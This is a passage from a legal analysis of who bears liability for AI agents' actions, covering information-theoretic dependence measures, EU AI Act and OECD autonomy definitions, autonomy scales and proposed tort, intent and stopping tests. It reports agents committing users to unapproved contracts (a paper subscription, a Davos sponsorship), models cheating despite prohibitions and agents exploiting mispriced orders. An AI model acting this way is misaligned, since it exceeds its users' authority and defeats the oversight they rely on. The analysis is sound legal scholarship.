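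One reply is that managers have interests of their own and software doesn't. *Agents Aren’t Agents* argues that people tend to look after themselves and that the law imposes duties of loyalty on legal agents to restrain that tendency, whereas an AI model has no "natural state" apart from the rules others have imposed on it. This difference is real, but it concerns what managers and models are, not who started the work or how much the instruction settled. A defender who relies on it is therefore giving a different reason for calling the agent a tool.

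Even for employees, the law doesn't treat the employer's instruction as covering everything that follows. Suppose a driver sent to deliver paper takes the van to visit a friend in another city and hits a cyclist there. The employer may escape liability because the trip was what the law calls a frolic. DeMott would give software users no such escape, and there is a decent reason for this. The cyclist can sue the driver, but nobody can sue a program, so a frolic exception for software could leave the victim with no one to sue. That reason concerns who should compensate the victim, and it holds whether or not the user's first instruction covers everything the software does. Employment law's tests of control, one proposed replacement for command dependence, also look beyond who gave the first order.

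### Which commander?

The first-instruction argument assumes that there is one commander. *Agents Aren't Agents* counts four parties who steer a typical agent. A trainer shapes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A host sets system instructions, a developer adds prompts and tools, and a user types a request. If "first" is taken literally, the first instruction is the trainer's, and every agent's actions would belong to the company that trained its model, which is not what a provider wants when it uses the argument to make its customers responsible.

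Counting only the first instruction about the task at hand, which is normally the user's, leaves two problems. The user's instruction doesn't always prevail, because the developer's prompt overrides it for reasons of safety and security, according to *Agents Aren’t Agents*. The user also may not be a person, since *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines "user" to include another AI agent.

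Sometimes the person who gives the command is on the other side of the deal. In another example from *Agents Aren't Agents*, a customer tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. The agent follows the customer's instruction, but the customer is at best a third party dealing with the airline. If the agent quoted the wrong fare, an attribution rule based only on who typed the instruction would hold the customer responsible. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible, which seems the right result.

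In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, two parties gave the agent instructions, but the Ninth Circuit relied on the route the data took, not on whose instruction came first. The law firm ZwillGen reads the ruling as suggesting that a developer isn't automatically responsible for an agent's activity, even if it built the agent and supplies instructions that help with the task. The judges acknowledged, in a passage McCarthy quotes, that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the analysis may change as agents act with "greater autonomy and less user direction".

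### Counting what an instruction settles

When several people's instructions shape an action, it is more useful to ask how much each instruction settled than who spoke first. Information theory offers a way to count this. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible outcome. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) explains that a fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

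Let *A* be the agent's action and *C* the user's command. *H*(*A*) is the user's uncertainty about the action before the command, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty left after it. The difference, called mutual information, is how much uncertainty the command removed.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent could buy paper from any of 64 equally likely sellers. *H*(*A*) is then log₂ 64, or 6 bits. If the command leaves 4 equally likely sellers, *H*(*A*|*C*) is 2 bits, so the command settled 4 of the 6 bits. (Strictly, *H*(*A*|*C*) is an average over every command the user might have given. Assume that each would have left four sellers.)

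If the agent makes 30 such choices independently, there are 180 bits of uncertainty at the start of the month, and the commands remove 120 of them. That is still two-thirds, so a long task doesn't by itself make an agent less dependent on commands, which partly supports the view that the first instruction covers what follows. But the remaining 60 bits correspond to about a billion billion ways the month could go. A user could easily have checked the four possible outcomes of one purchase, but can't check that many.

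Watching the agent can reduce the uncertainty that the instruction leaves, but only as far as the user learns something. Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller gathers from a physical system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than control without observation could. By analogy, an alert that reads either "fine" or "problem" gives the user at most one bit, which is very little supervision for a month of purchases.

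The measure can also divide credit between two commanders. Suppose the provider has approved 16 of the 64 sellers, and the user asks for recycled paper, which 8 of the 64 sell. Four sellers meet both requirements. Together the two instructions settle 4 bits, but each party's share depends on whose instruction is counted first.

| Counted first | Settled by the user | Settled by the provider | Left to the agent |
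|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 3 bits (64 to 8) | 1 bit (8 to 4) | 2 bits |
| The provider's list | 2 bits (16 to 4) | 2 bits (64 to 16) | 2 bits |

Krakauer and colleagues describe the same ambiguity between a living system and its environment. In the extreme case, neither one alone determines anything about the outcome. For example, when two switches control a staircase light, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. If a developer's setting and a user's request combine like this, there is no sensible way to divide credit for the result between them.

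### From dependence to autonomy

The 2 bits left to the agent aren't necessarily a sign of autonomy, because the agent might be choosing at random, like a lottery machine. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed a measure that can tell the difference. It asks how much a system's own previous state reveals about its next state once the history of its environment is known:

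autonomy = *H*(next state | environment's history) − *H*(next state | environment's history and system's previous state)

The command can be treated as the environment and the purchase as the next state. If the agent's saved notes determine which of the four sellers it picks, the second term is zero and the agent scores 2 bits. If it picks at random, its notes don't help predict the choice and it scores zero.

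But the notes may have come from earlier commands or web pages. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared this measure with others on small artificial agents evolved to follow a path. Agents that needed memory scored about 1 bit, and those that didn't scored about zero. The 1 bit probably reflected something the agents had sensed earlier, and Albantakis thought it might disappear if the calculation included more of the past. With a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise.

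This is close to a mathematical version of the first-instruction argument. If someone traces an agent's behavior back far enough, only chance remains as the agent's own contribution. But the same might be true of the purchasing manager, whose judgment also came from training and experience. Albantakis concludes that memory gives a system some independence from its immediate surroundings and shouldn't be discounted altogether. That seems right for law too, since the law doesn't attribute a manager's decision to a former teacher.

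*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published match to comparing *H*(*A*) with *H*(*A*|*C*). It defines an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions, and proves that plasticity is above zero exactly when, at some step, knowing the observations lowers uncertainty about the action. It also proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, meaning the environment's power to influence the agent. If the agent observed only the user's commands, its dependence on them would equal the user's power over it. But real agents also read web pages and strangers' emails, so an agent can be highly plastic and still largely ignore its user.

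One of their results is that plasticity must be zero in a completely deterministic environment, because nothing in it could have gone differently. This makes the measure awkward to apply to standing instructions. If a user would have given the same command whatever happened, the command conveys zero bits of information, however faithfully the agent follows it. Anyone using the measure therefore has to decide which other commands the user might have given.

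### Whose uncertainty, and about what

The 4-of-6 result applies to a user who doesn't know how the agent will choose among the last four sellers. An engineer at the provider may know that the agent always picks the cheapest, and may also know every seller's price. For that engineer, the same command leaves no uncertainty, even though the agent hasn't changed. A similar difficulty arose in *Quoine*, where the result could depend on whether the court examined the trader's state of mind or the programmer's.

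*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The objection matters less in court than in science, because judges routinely choose a perspective, as when they ask what a reasonable trader would have thought. A court could adopt the uncertainty of a reasonable user, but the mathematics can't justify choosing the user's perspective over the engineer's, so the court would need a legal reason for that choice.

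An expert witness could estimate the numbers by restoring an agent's saved state and running it a thousand times with different commands. The estimates would apply only to the test conditions because, as Albantakis notes, such values depend on the task environment and aren't intrinsic properties of the agent. Researchers are still developing the measures. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) focuses on a single agent in one environment, which is closer to what a lawsuit would need.

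A more serious problem is that bits don't measure how much a choice matters. Choosing among four sellers with the same price and terms takes 2 bits, while choosing between a single box and a yearlong subscription takes at most 1. Rare disasters also add little to the count. If an agent told never to delete files still deletes them 1% of the time, only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, so the command looks almost completely effective by this measure. A court could weight each outcome by the harm it would cause, but then the result would depend mostly on the weights it chose.

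The measure doesn't capture obedience either. An agent that always did the opposite of what its user said, buying when told to sell and selling when told to buy, would count as perfectly dependent on commands, because each command would leave no uncertainty about what the agent would do.

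## Autonomy by degrees: the EU AI Act, the OECD and scales of autonomy

Legislators and policy researchers also treat autonomy as a matter of degree, though they describe it in words rather than measure it in bits. They consider a system more autonomous the less it needs people. An agent that takes two million steps can then be placed on a scale without anyone having to decide whether it is still a tool. However, the scales measure different things, and so far very little in the law depends on where a system falls on them.

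### Waiting for a prompt

Under Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, an AI system runs on machines, is designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy", and may adapt once it is in use. Such a system pursues explicit or implicit objectives by inferring from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains this autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

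The European Commission, the EU's executive body, approved its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) as a draft in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines interpret the autonomy requirement as excluding only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. A system that needs a person to enter its inputs by hand still counts if it can generate an output that nobody controls manually or has "explicitly and exactly specified". A provider would therefore have little room to argue that its chatbot has no independence from human involvement because it sits idle until a user types something.

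Waiting for a prompt therefore doesn't take a system outside the Act, so the activation condition makes no difference here. Someone who types "write a poem about Leeds" has started the chatbot but hasn't specified any of the poem's lines. For a system to fall outside the Act for lack of autonomy, its provider would have to show that it meets a very strict version of the content condition, in which a person determines the output as exactly as a typist determines each letter.

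The Commission's other example is relevant to the argument that a first instruction covers everything an agent does afterward. People delegate a process to an expert system, which then produces a recommendation on its own from input that a person supplied. All of its work traces back to the delegation, and the European Commission still finds some independence of action. (The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it would be surprising if the Court adopted a reading that left out chatbots.)

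The old inventory program, with its single fixed rule, is probably outside the Act because it doesn't infer anything. Recital 12 excludes systems that rely on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", but this program has considerable independence from human intervention without any capacity to infer.

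Inference doesn't clearly separate AI from other software either. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI because they reason from their knowledge, even though human experts supplied it. It excludes some systems for mathematical optimization, including some that use linear regression, although they can infer in a narrow way.

The Act's reference to "implicit objectives" suits agents, perhaps better than its drafters expected. The Commission explains that nobody needs to have stated these objectives. They can arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment, and an observer may deduce them from what the system does. Under the Act, the paper-buying agent's self-set aim of finding the lowest price per box could be an implicit objective, whereas CONTU's view of the computer as an inert instrument left no room for such objectives.

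### Few duties depend on the level

Once a system counts as an AI system, its degree of autonomy has little effect on its provider's duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent's regulatory profile depends on the field it works in, what it does to outside systems, and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act even if a recruiter confirms every step, while the paper-buying agent is not, even though it runs unattended for a month.

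This is a fair objection to describing the Act as a law of autonomy levels, but it isn't much of an objection to the Act itself, because a closely supervised AI agent used in hiring can do far more harm than an unsupervised one that buys printer paper.

The level of autonomy does matter for some requirements. The Commission's guidelines call it an important consideration when a provider designs human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that a draft European standard on risk management would require providers to take it into account. It can also affect the companies that make general-purpose models, the large models on which most agents run. The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when the Commission designates models as posing systemic risk. Providers of those models have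 extra duties to manage risk.

The Commission's clearest statement on agents is on the same page and creates no separate category for them. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note from May, treats this as confirmation that the Act fully covers agents. The Commission is more cautious and calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary".

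More specific guidance followed on July 20, 2026, when the Commission published its final transparency guidelines. They aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* reports that they include wording specifically about agents. Since August 2, providers have had to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* reports that the Commission gives agents as an example of such systems. If the paper-buying agent chats with a salesperson about a discount, this duty probably applies. It would still apply if the user had approved every message, because it depends on whom the agent talks to.

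### The OECD's version

Article 3(1) closely resembles the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) quotes the two alongside several others. Both describe a machine-based system that infers, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence its environment. But the OECD doesn't list autonomy among the things that make a system AI. It adds separately that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

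The OECD treats autonomy as something that varies between AI systems, while the Commission treats it as a condition of being an AI system. In theory, a system with no autonomy could meet the OECD's definition but not the EU's. In practice, the two definitions probably cover nearly the same systems, because the Commission requires little independence and it is hard to think of a system that infers its own outputs without having that much.

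The OECD returned to the subject in February 2026 with a paper on agentic AI. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the OECD paper maps the features commonly attributed to agents onto the existing definition and proposes distinguishing agentic systems by their autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. The proposal would therefore separate a hiring agent from one that buys paper by what each is for, as well as by how autonomous each is.

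### Three scales

Neither the Act nor the OECD definition contains a scale that an expert witness could use. Researchers have proposed several, but they disagree about what to rate, partly because they disagree about what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that even leading companies emphasize different properties. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which mostly concerns supervision. Anthropic's definition, in which language models direct their own processes and tool use, is closer to the content condition.

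*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without user involvement. Its five levels differ by the user's role. To illustrate them, the paper imagines an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and receives the same request each time, to help the user work out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared.

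1. **Operator.** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks the user which topics to explore further. The user can comment or pause it but can't take over.
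4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only if it gets stuck, needs a password, or wants a decision confirmed, such as the format of the report.
5. **Observer.** The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise influence it.

Since the model never changes, the example supports the claim that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

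*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. It describes a level 1 agent as one that "acts on command", which would put command dependence at the bottom of the scale. The original scale is slightly looser, since it lets a level 1 agent watch what the user is doing and offer help unasked, as long as the agent doesn't act on its own suggestions without approval.

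A "user" can be another AI agent, so an agent that takes every step at a second agent's direction is at level 1, even if no person is watching either of them.

The lowest level of autonomy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), A.0, matches command dependence more closely. A system at this level is "entirely dependent" on its principal for its ability to act, and can act only as the principal dictates. Together, these are almost exactly the activation and content conditions. Higher levels depend largely on how many tasks the system can perform. At A.1 it can perform a single automated task, at A.2 a range of them, and at A.5 every task without oversight or control.

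Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate three properties besides autonomy: efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. This gives each system a profile, which shows differences that a single autonomy level could easily hide. A trading program that moves millions of dollars but does nothing else would score high on efficacy and low on generality, while a chatbot that discusses everything but can't act on any of it would score the reverse.

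Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the European think tank produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, is the most directly legal of the three. It classifies agents by who decides *when* they act and who decides *how*, roughly the activation and content conditions. It also takes into account how broad an agent's functions are and how much of the outside world it can reach. The lowest level is a tool that needs an instruction for each action.

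Interface wants courts to use its levels to decide who pays for harm, on the model of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act. Users would generally bear liability while they are "in charge", at levels 1 to 3. At levels 4 and 5, liability would move toward the developers, a group that includes whoever built the model and whoever built the software around it. For level 5 agents, Interface suggests that strict liability may be appropriate. (Level 3 is less settled than this makes it sound, because the brief's summary has responsibility starting to shift there.)

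### Where the paper buyer belongs

The agent that keeps an office in printer paper lands in quite different places on these scales.

| Scale | What it rates | The paper-buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Level 4 if the user must approve purchases, otherwise close to level 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mainly the range of tasks the system can perform | About A.2, with low generality |
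| Interface | Who decides when and how, the breadth of functions, and access | Level 1 or 2 by breadth, about level 4 by control and access |

Without an approval step, the agent is near the top of the scale based on the user's role, but just short of level 5 because its user can still send it a new instruction. It is in the lower half of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it automates a range of tasks (checking stock, comparing prices and placing orders) but far from all tasks. The same agent can therefore be rated very differently on the two scales without either rating being wrong.

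Its low generality is debatable. The assignment is narrow, but the underlying model could probably also draft contracts or write software, so an evaluator has to decide whether to rate the assignment or the model.

Interface's criteria conflict here. The job is narrow, which suggests a low level of autonomy. But a timer starts the agent, the agent chooses how to do the job, and it can visit any seller on the web, which all suggest a higher level. The brief has no rule for combining the criteria into one level, and that level determines whether the user was "in charge" when the agent accepted a yearlong subscription.

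The scales also define the highest level of autonomy differently. A level 5 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme needs no user, while an A.5 system can do everything. The standard ISO/IEC 22989 reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or domain of use, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* dismisses as "the domain of science fiction". A contract or statute that mentions a "fully autonomous" agent would have to specify which definition applies.

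An autonomy level is also a poor guide to how much damage a step can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five user roles for regulated industries, adds a separate scale for what a system can reach. It treats the need for a person's approval as a matter of autonomy, and reversibility as a property of the action itself. Requiring approval would have moved the paper buyer down a level without making the subscription any easier to cancel.

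### Who sets the level

One product can operate at several levels of autonomy, sometimes within an afternoon. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, turn off its default approvals in many of their sessions. A regulator that rated the product by its default settings would mislabel those sessions, and one that rated it by its most permissive setting would mislabel most of the others.

One reply is to rate a particular setup instead of a product. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent won't exceed the level claimed. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. New tools or a new environment could invalidate the certificate, and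 the developer would then have to renew it.

This might work for a company that deploys the same agent for a year, but it looks much harder for a personal agent whose user connects another account every week. Clicking "Always allow" also changes the setup, so either the certificate has to cover that option from the start or the provider has to remove it.

Outside certification also addresses the worry that providers will pick whichever label suits them. They may have good reason to, because if users are generally liable up to level 3, a provider can protect itself by having its agent consult the user more often. Interface sees this incentive as an advantage because it would lead developers to build better controls, such as approvals for payments. Some developers would do that, but others could add a token approval step, like the "Make Call" button that Hilton's employees clicked.

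*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4. It also points out that an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Basing levels on the user's formal role would put these two agents at different levels and could make different people liable for them.

Users have the opposite incentive. Interface warns that someone might carelessly deploy a level 5 agent, believing that less control means less liability. The UK's rules for cars avoid some of this problem because a regulator authorizes the vehicle before its user gets any immunity, but Interface acknowledges that nothing comparable exists for agents. It concludes that neither users nor developers should escape liability entirely. That is sensible, but it makes the level one piece of evidence about whether each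 of them took reasonable care, rather than the test of who is liable.

### Testing a claimed level

Someone also has to check a system's autonomy label, but the available tests tend to measure capability instead. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) notes in its review of existing methods that researchers have often rated autonomy using tasks that take people minutes, hours or days. A model that completes a day-long task is highly capable, but a developer can still make it ask permission before every step.

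*Measuring AI agent autonomy* proposes rating an agent's autonomy by reading its code. It develops a method for applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents, and tries it on a few of them. An inspector can check whether the code requires a person's approval, and can do so without the cost and risk of running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept the method as a first check but object that code can't show how users and agents interact in practice. For example, the code would show that an approval button exists but not whether anyone reads the message above it.

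Their alternative, an *assisted evaluation*, looks for the least help an agent needs:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, a standby user joins in, at first only to approve or reject what the agent proposes.
3. The user becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches the threshold. The kind of help it needed then determines its level.

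This makes the autonomy level depend on capability again. Suppose a badly made agent orders toner instead of paper and never asks anyone about it. It fails when it works alone, so the evaluators keep adding human help and end up giving it a low autonomy level. But its designers built it to run without users, and it will do so in the office however badly it performs, so it is highly autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition. An evaluator would do better to record how often the agent stopped for a person and score its success separately.

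### Permissions and code

Osmond and Jego compared eleven legal and policy frameworks with developers' technical documentation, and they call "levels of autonomy" a fallacy. In their view, a chatbot becomes a different kind of system, an agent, when a developer puts the model in an agent loop. Gradually removing people from the process doesn't make it one. An old, small model with such a loop and write access to a database is an agent, while the most advanced model is not if it only answers questions.

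They conclude that legal definitions focus on the wrong things. They argue that an agent's system prompt, its permissions, the sandbox that confines it and the *orchestration code*, which runs the agent's loop and carries out tool calls, govern its conduct. If an agent reads personal data it didn't need, they would ask who gave it access rather than how autonomous it was.

They are right about permissions. If the paper-buying agent had been unable to open accounts or accept terms, it could not have subscribed to anything, whatever its level on any autonomy scale. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly advises providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

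Osmond and Jego's case against degrees of autonomy is weaker. They describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's text and the execution of a command. But a developer can require confirmation for payments and not for searches. The loop may be a change in kind, but autonomy can still vary by degree within it, because two agents with identical loops can differ in how many of their actions need a person's confirmation, and in which ones.

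They also treat the system prompt, like the agent's permissions, as a strict boundary on what the agent does. But some models in Kouremetis's tests cheated despite explicit prohibitions. Osmond and Jego make a similar criticism of a proposal for agents that would consider treaty obligations before acting, calling it "merely advanced prompt engineering". For a regulator, a system prompt that says "never accept a subscription" is evidence of what the developer wanted, but a payment tool that rejects recurring charges is better evidence of what the agent can do.

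They also complain that the Act's roles of provider and deployer don't fit a business that takes another company's model, adds a loop, and connects the result to its own database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* answers, fairly convincingly, that the model and the agent are separate objects under the Act, and each can have its own provider. The business would probably be the agent's provider, so the Act can apply to the people who chose the agent's permissions. However, the Act's human-oversight requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, they would not require an approval step before a yearlong contract for printer paper.

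## Proposed legal tests: control, planning, intent and interruption

A court usually has to decide which person is liable, and rating an agent's autonomy on a scale doesn't settle that. When the printer-paper agent commits its user to a year of deliveries, the seller wants $720, the user doesn't want to pay it, and the provider wants no part in the dispute. Several recent proposals therefore focus less on how autonomous the agent is and more on its legal relation to the people around it, such as that of a contractor to a client or a dog to its owner.

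### Who chose the means

Tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breach of contract, has long used a control test to decide whether a business is liable for the negligence of someone who works for it. A business that controls how the worker does the job is generally an employer and is liable. A business that asks only for a result has usually hired an independent contractor and generally isn't liable.

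Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies it to AI agents as part of a wider scheme. The scheme draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentional action through plans that guide and limit a person's later choices. People who act together fit their plans to one another's. An AI agent can appear to do the same, since it breaks a user's goal into steps and adjusts to feedback, but it has no real commitment to a shared plan. Yao wants courts to find the point where the agent's steps departed from what its user had authorized, and sorts cases into three types:

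- *Pure tool use.* The user controls every step, as with a calculator. Ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply.
- *Collaborative planning.* The person and the agent share the work. If the user sets the goal and the agent picks the means, the control test applies. If the agent advises and a person acts on the advice, the rules on professional advice apply, as when lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.
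- *Autonomous drift.* The agent changes its aims or starts something new without checking with the user. This resembles an employee's frolic, so the user isn't liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

A court would classify the particular step that did the harm, because one incident can pass through several types. It would put four questions to the agent's log, the record of its instructions, tool calls and approvals:

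1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or legally consequential?

A step that served the user's goal counts as collaborative planning even if the user never authorized it. A step is drift only if it did not serve that goal or if the agent was pursuing a new final aim. Crossing a high-risk boundary doesn't change this classification, but it means the agent should have asked the user first.

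Yao's example closest to the paper agent comes from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as a means to the goal Heyneman had set, so the control test applies. Because Heyneman had neither chosen nor approved that means, the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

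The result is the same for the paper subscription, because the agent's notes connect it to the user's goal. A yearlong contract is legally consequential, so the agent should have asked the user first. The user would bear more of the fault if they had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts. Clicking "Always allow" for a single $60 box probably wouldn't be enough, because Yao would count a waiver against the user only if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk.

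However, this framework is for torts, and the seller's $720 claim is in contract. The user might have to pay the seller and then try to recover the money from the provider, which could be difficult because American product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. The framework works better for the other harms Yao discusses, such as defamation and self-harm, than for the Davos agent. A court could still use the four questions to decide what the user had authorized, but it would need contract or agency law to release the user from the deal.

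Users also seem to benefit from giving vague instructions under the control test, since a user who specifies less looks more like the client of a contractor. Among humans this is tolerable because the victim can sue the contractor. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, which also addresses the worry that a frolic rule for software would leave victims with nobody to sue. This doesn't help victims much if the developer has no money, and Yao accepts that insurance or compensation funds would have to cover such cases.

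### Treating an agent's conduct as intended

In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (Virginia, 1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had looked serious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, use the case to argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what someone was thinking. Courts infer it from behavior, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional under one legal doctrine without deciding whether the agent has a mind or making it a legal person.

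Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

1. **Autonomy and initiative.** Does the system start actions or choose means without real-time human control, and how far did it go beyond the original direction?
2. **Goal persistence.** Does it adapt to obstacles and keep pursuing an objective?
3. **Inducement of reliance.** Did its makers design it to win trust or emotional engagement?
4. **Opacity.** Is it impossible to explain or reconstruct its behavior in a meaningful way, even for its designers?
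5. **Deployment context.** Does it work in a high-risk field such as healthcare, or with children or other vulnerable people?

The court would weigh these factors for the doctrine at issue and then divide responsibility among the developer, the deployer, the user and whoever built the system into a workflow. It would never hold the agent itself liable.

This almost reverses the reasoning in *Bockhorst*, where State Farm was responsible because its computer did only what people had told it to do. For Gervais and Nay, a wider gap between the instruction and the act makes a stronger case for treating the act as legally significant. Nobody could escape responsibility just by showing that the content condition had failed. (A 2025 California statute takes a similar line on autonomy as a defense.)

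They also tested whether agents behave as the first two factors describe. In fifty trials with one setback after another, the agents never abandoned their objective, and under extreme constraints some switched programming languages without any hint to do so. The results support using the factors to describe agents but can't show how much weight a court should give each one.

The paper agent scores high on the first two factors, initiative and persistence, because it set itself the aim of finding the lowest price per box and kept going when the usual seller ran out. It scores low on the others because nobody designed it to be charming, its notes explain its choice, and office supplies are not a sensitive field. For contract law, those two factors are probably enough to treat the subscription as a deliberate acceptance and attribute it to the user. The user would then owe the $720, although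 the same conduct could be evidence against the provider in a separate claim about the agent's design.

The approach would help more with the hypothetical buyers whose agents knowingly ordered mispriced printers. A court could treat such an order as a deliberate attempt to exploit the mistake, which would close much of the gap that *Quoine* leaves.

Gervais and Nay consider the objection that this is personhood under another name. They reply that a finding of intent under one doctrine doesn't carry over to others, that humans remain responsible, and that the agent gains no rights. Their reply is convincing, but it is less clear how judges would apply the factors consistently, because they have no weights and no threshold. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026), Lee, Ryan and colleagues at the law firm Jones Walker recommend using the factors to organize claims and evidence, but caution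 that they are not yet elements of any recognized legal test.

Opacity also fits badly with the other factors, because being unable to explain why an agent did something is hardly a sign that the act was intentional. Gervais and Nay include it because requiring proof of a specific human intent would favor defendants who deploy systems nobody understands. That is a good reason to shift the burden of proof, but it would be clearer to do so explicitly than to count opacity as evidence of intent.

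### Who could have stopped it

The activation condition concerns who starts a system, while *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) concerns who can end its activity. It sets out four questions for any rule about stopping a machine: what can be halted, who may halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts. These are easy to answer for an escalator, where anyone who sees a person trapped may press the red button to stop the machine.

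An AI agent has at least six places where someone could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control them, and halting one can leave the others running. If the model stops producing text, for example, tool calls it has already issued may still go through.

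A government can also have the legal authority to order a restriction that a developer lacks the technical capacity to apply selectively. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Perez used two language models to code reports of AI harm and kept 1,213 incidents for analysis. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those cases, a stop was possible in principle but a condition for it was missing, and in 506 of the 632 the missing condition was legal or institutional authority. For agentic systems, by contrast, the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. But only 6 of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so this is weak evidence about agents like the paper buyer.

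The law rarely fills these gaps. Seven of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain a binding stop requirement. The proposed remedy would require whoever controls each site to keep a working means of stopping the system and to use it when ordered. A public agency could also issue short-lived emergency orders to hosting and computing companies to prevent serious, imminent harm.

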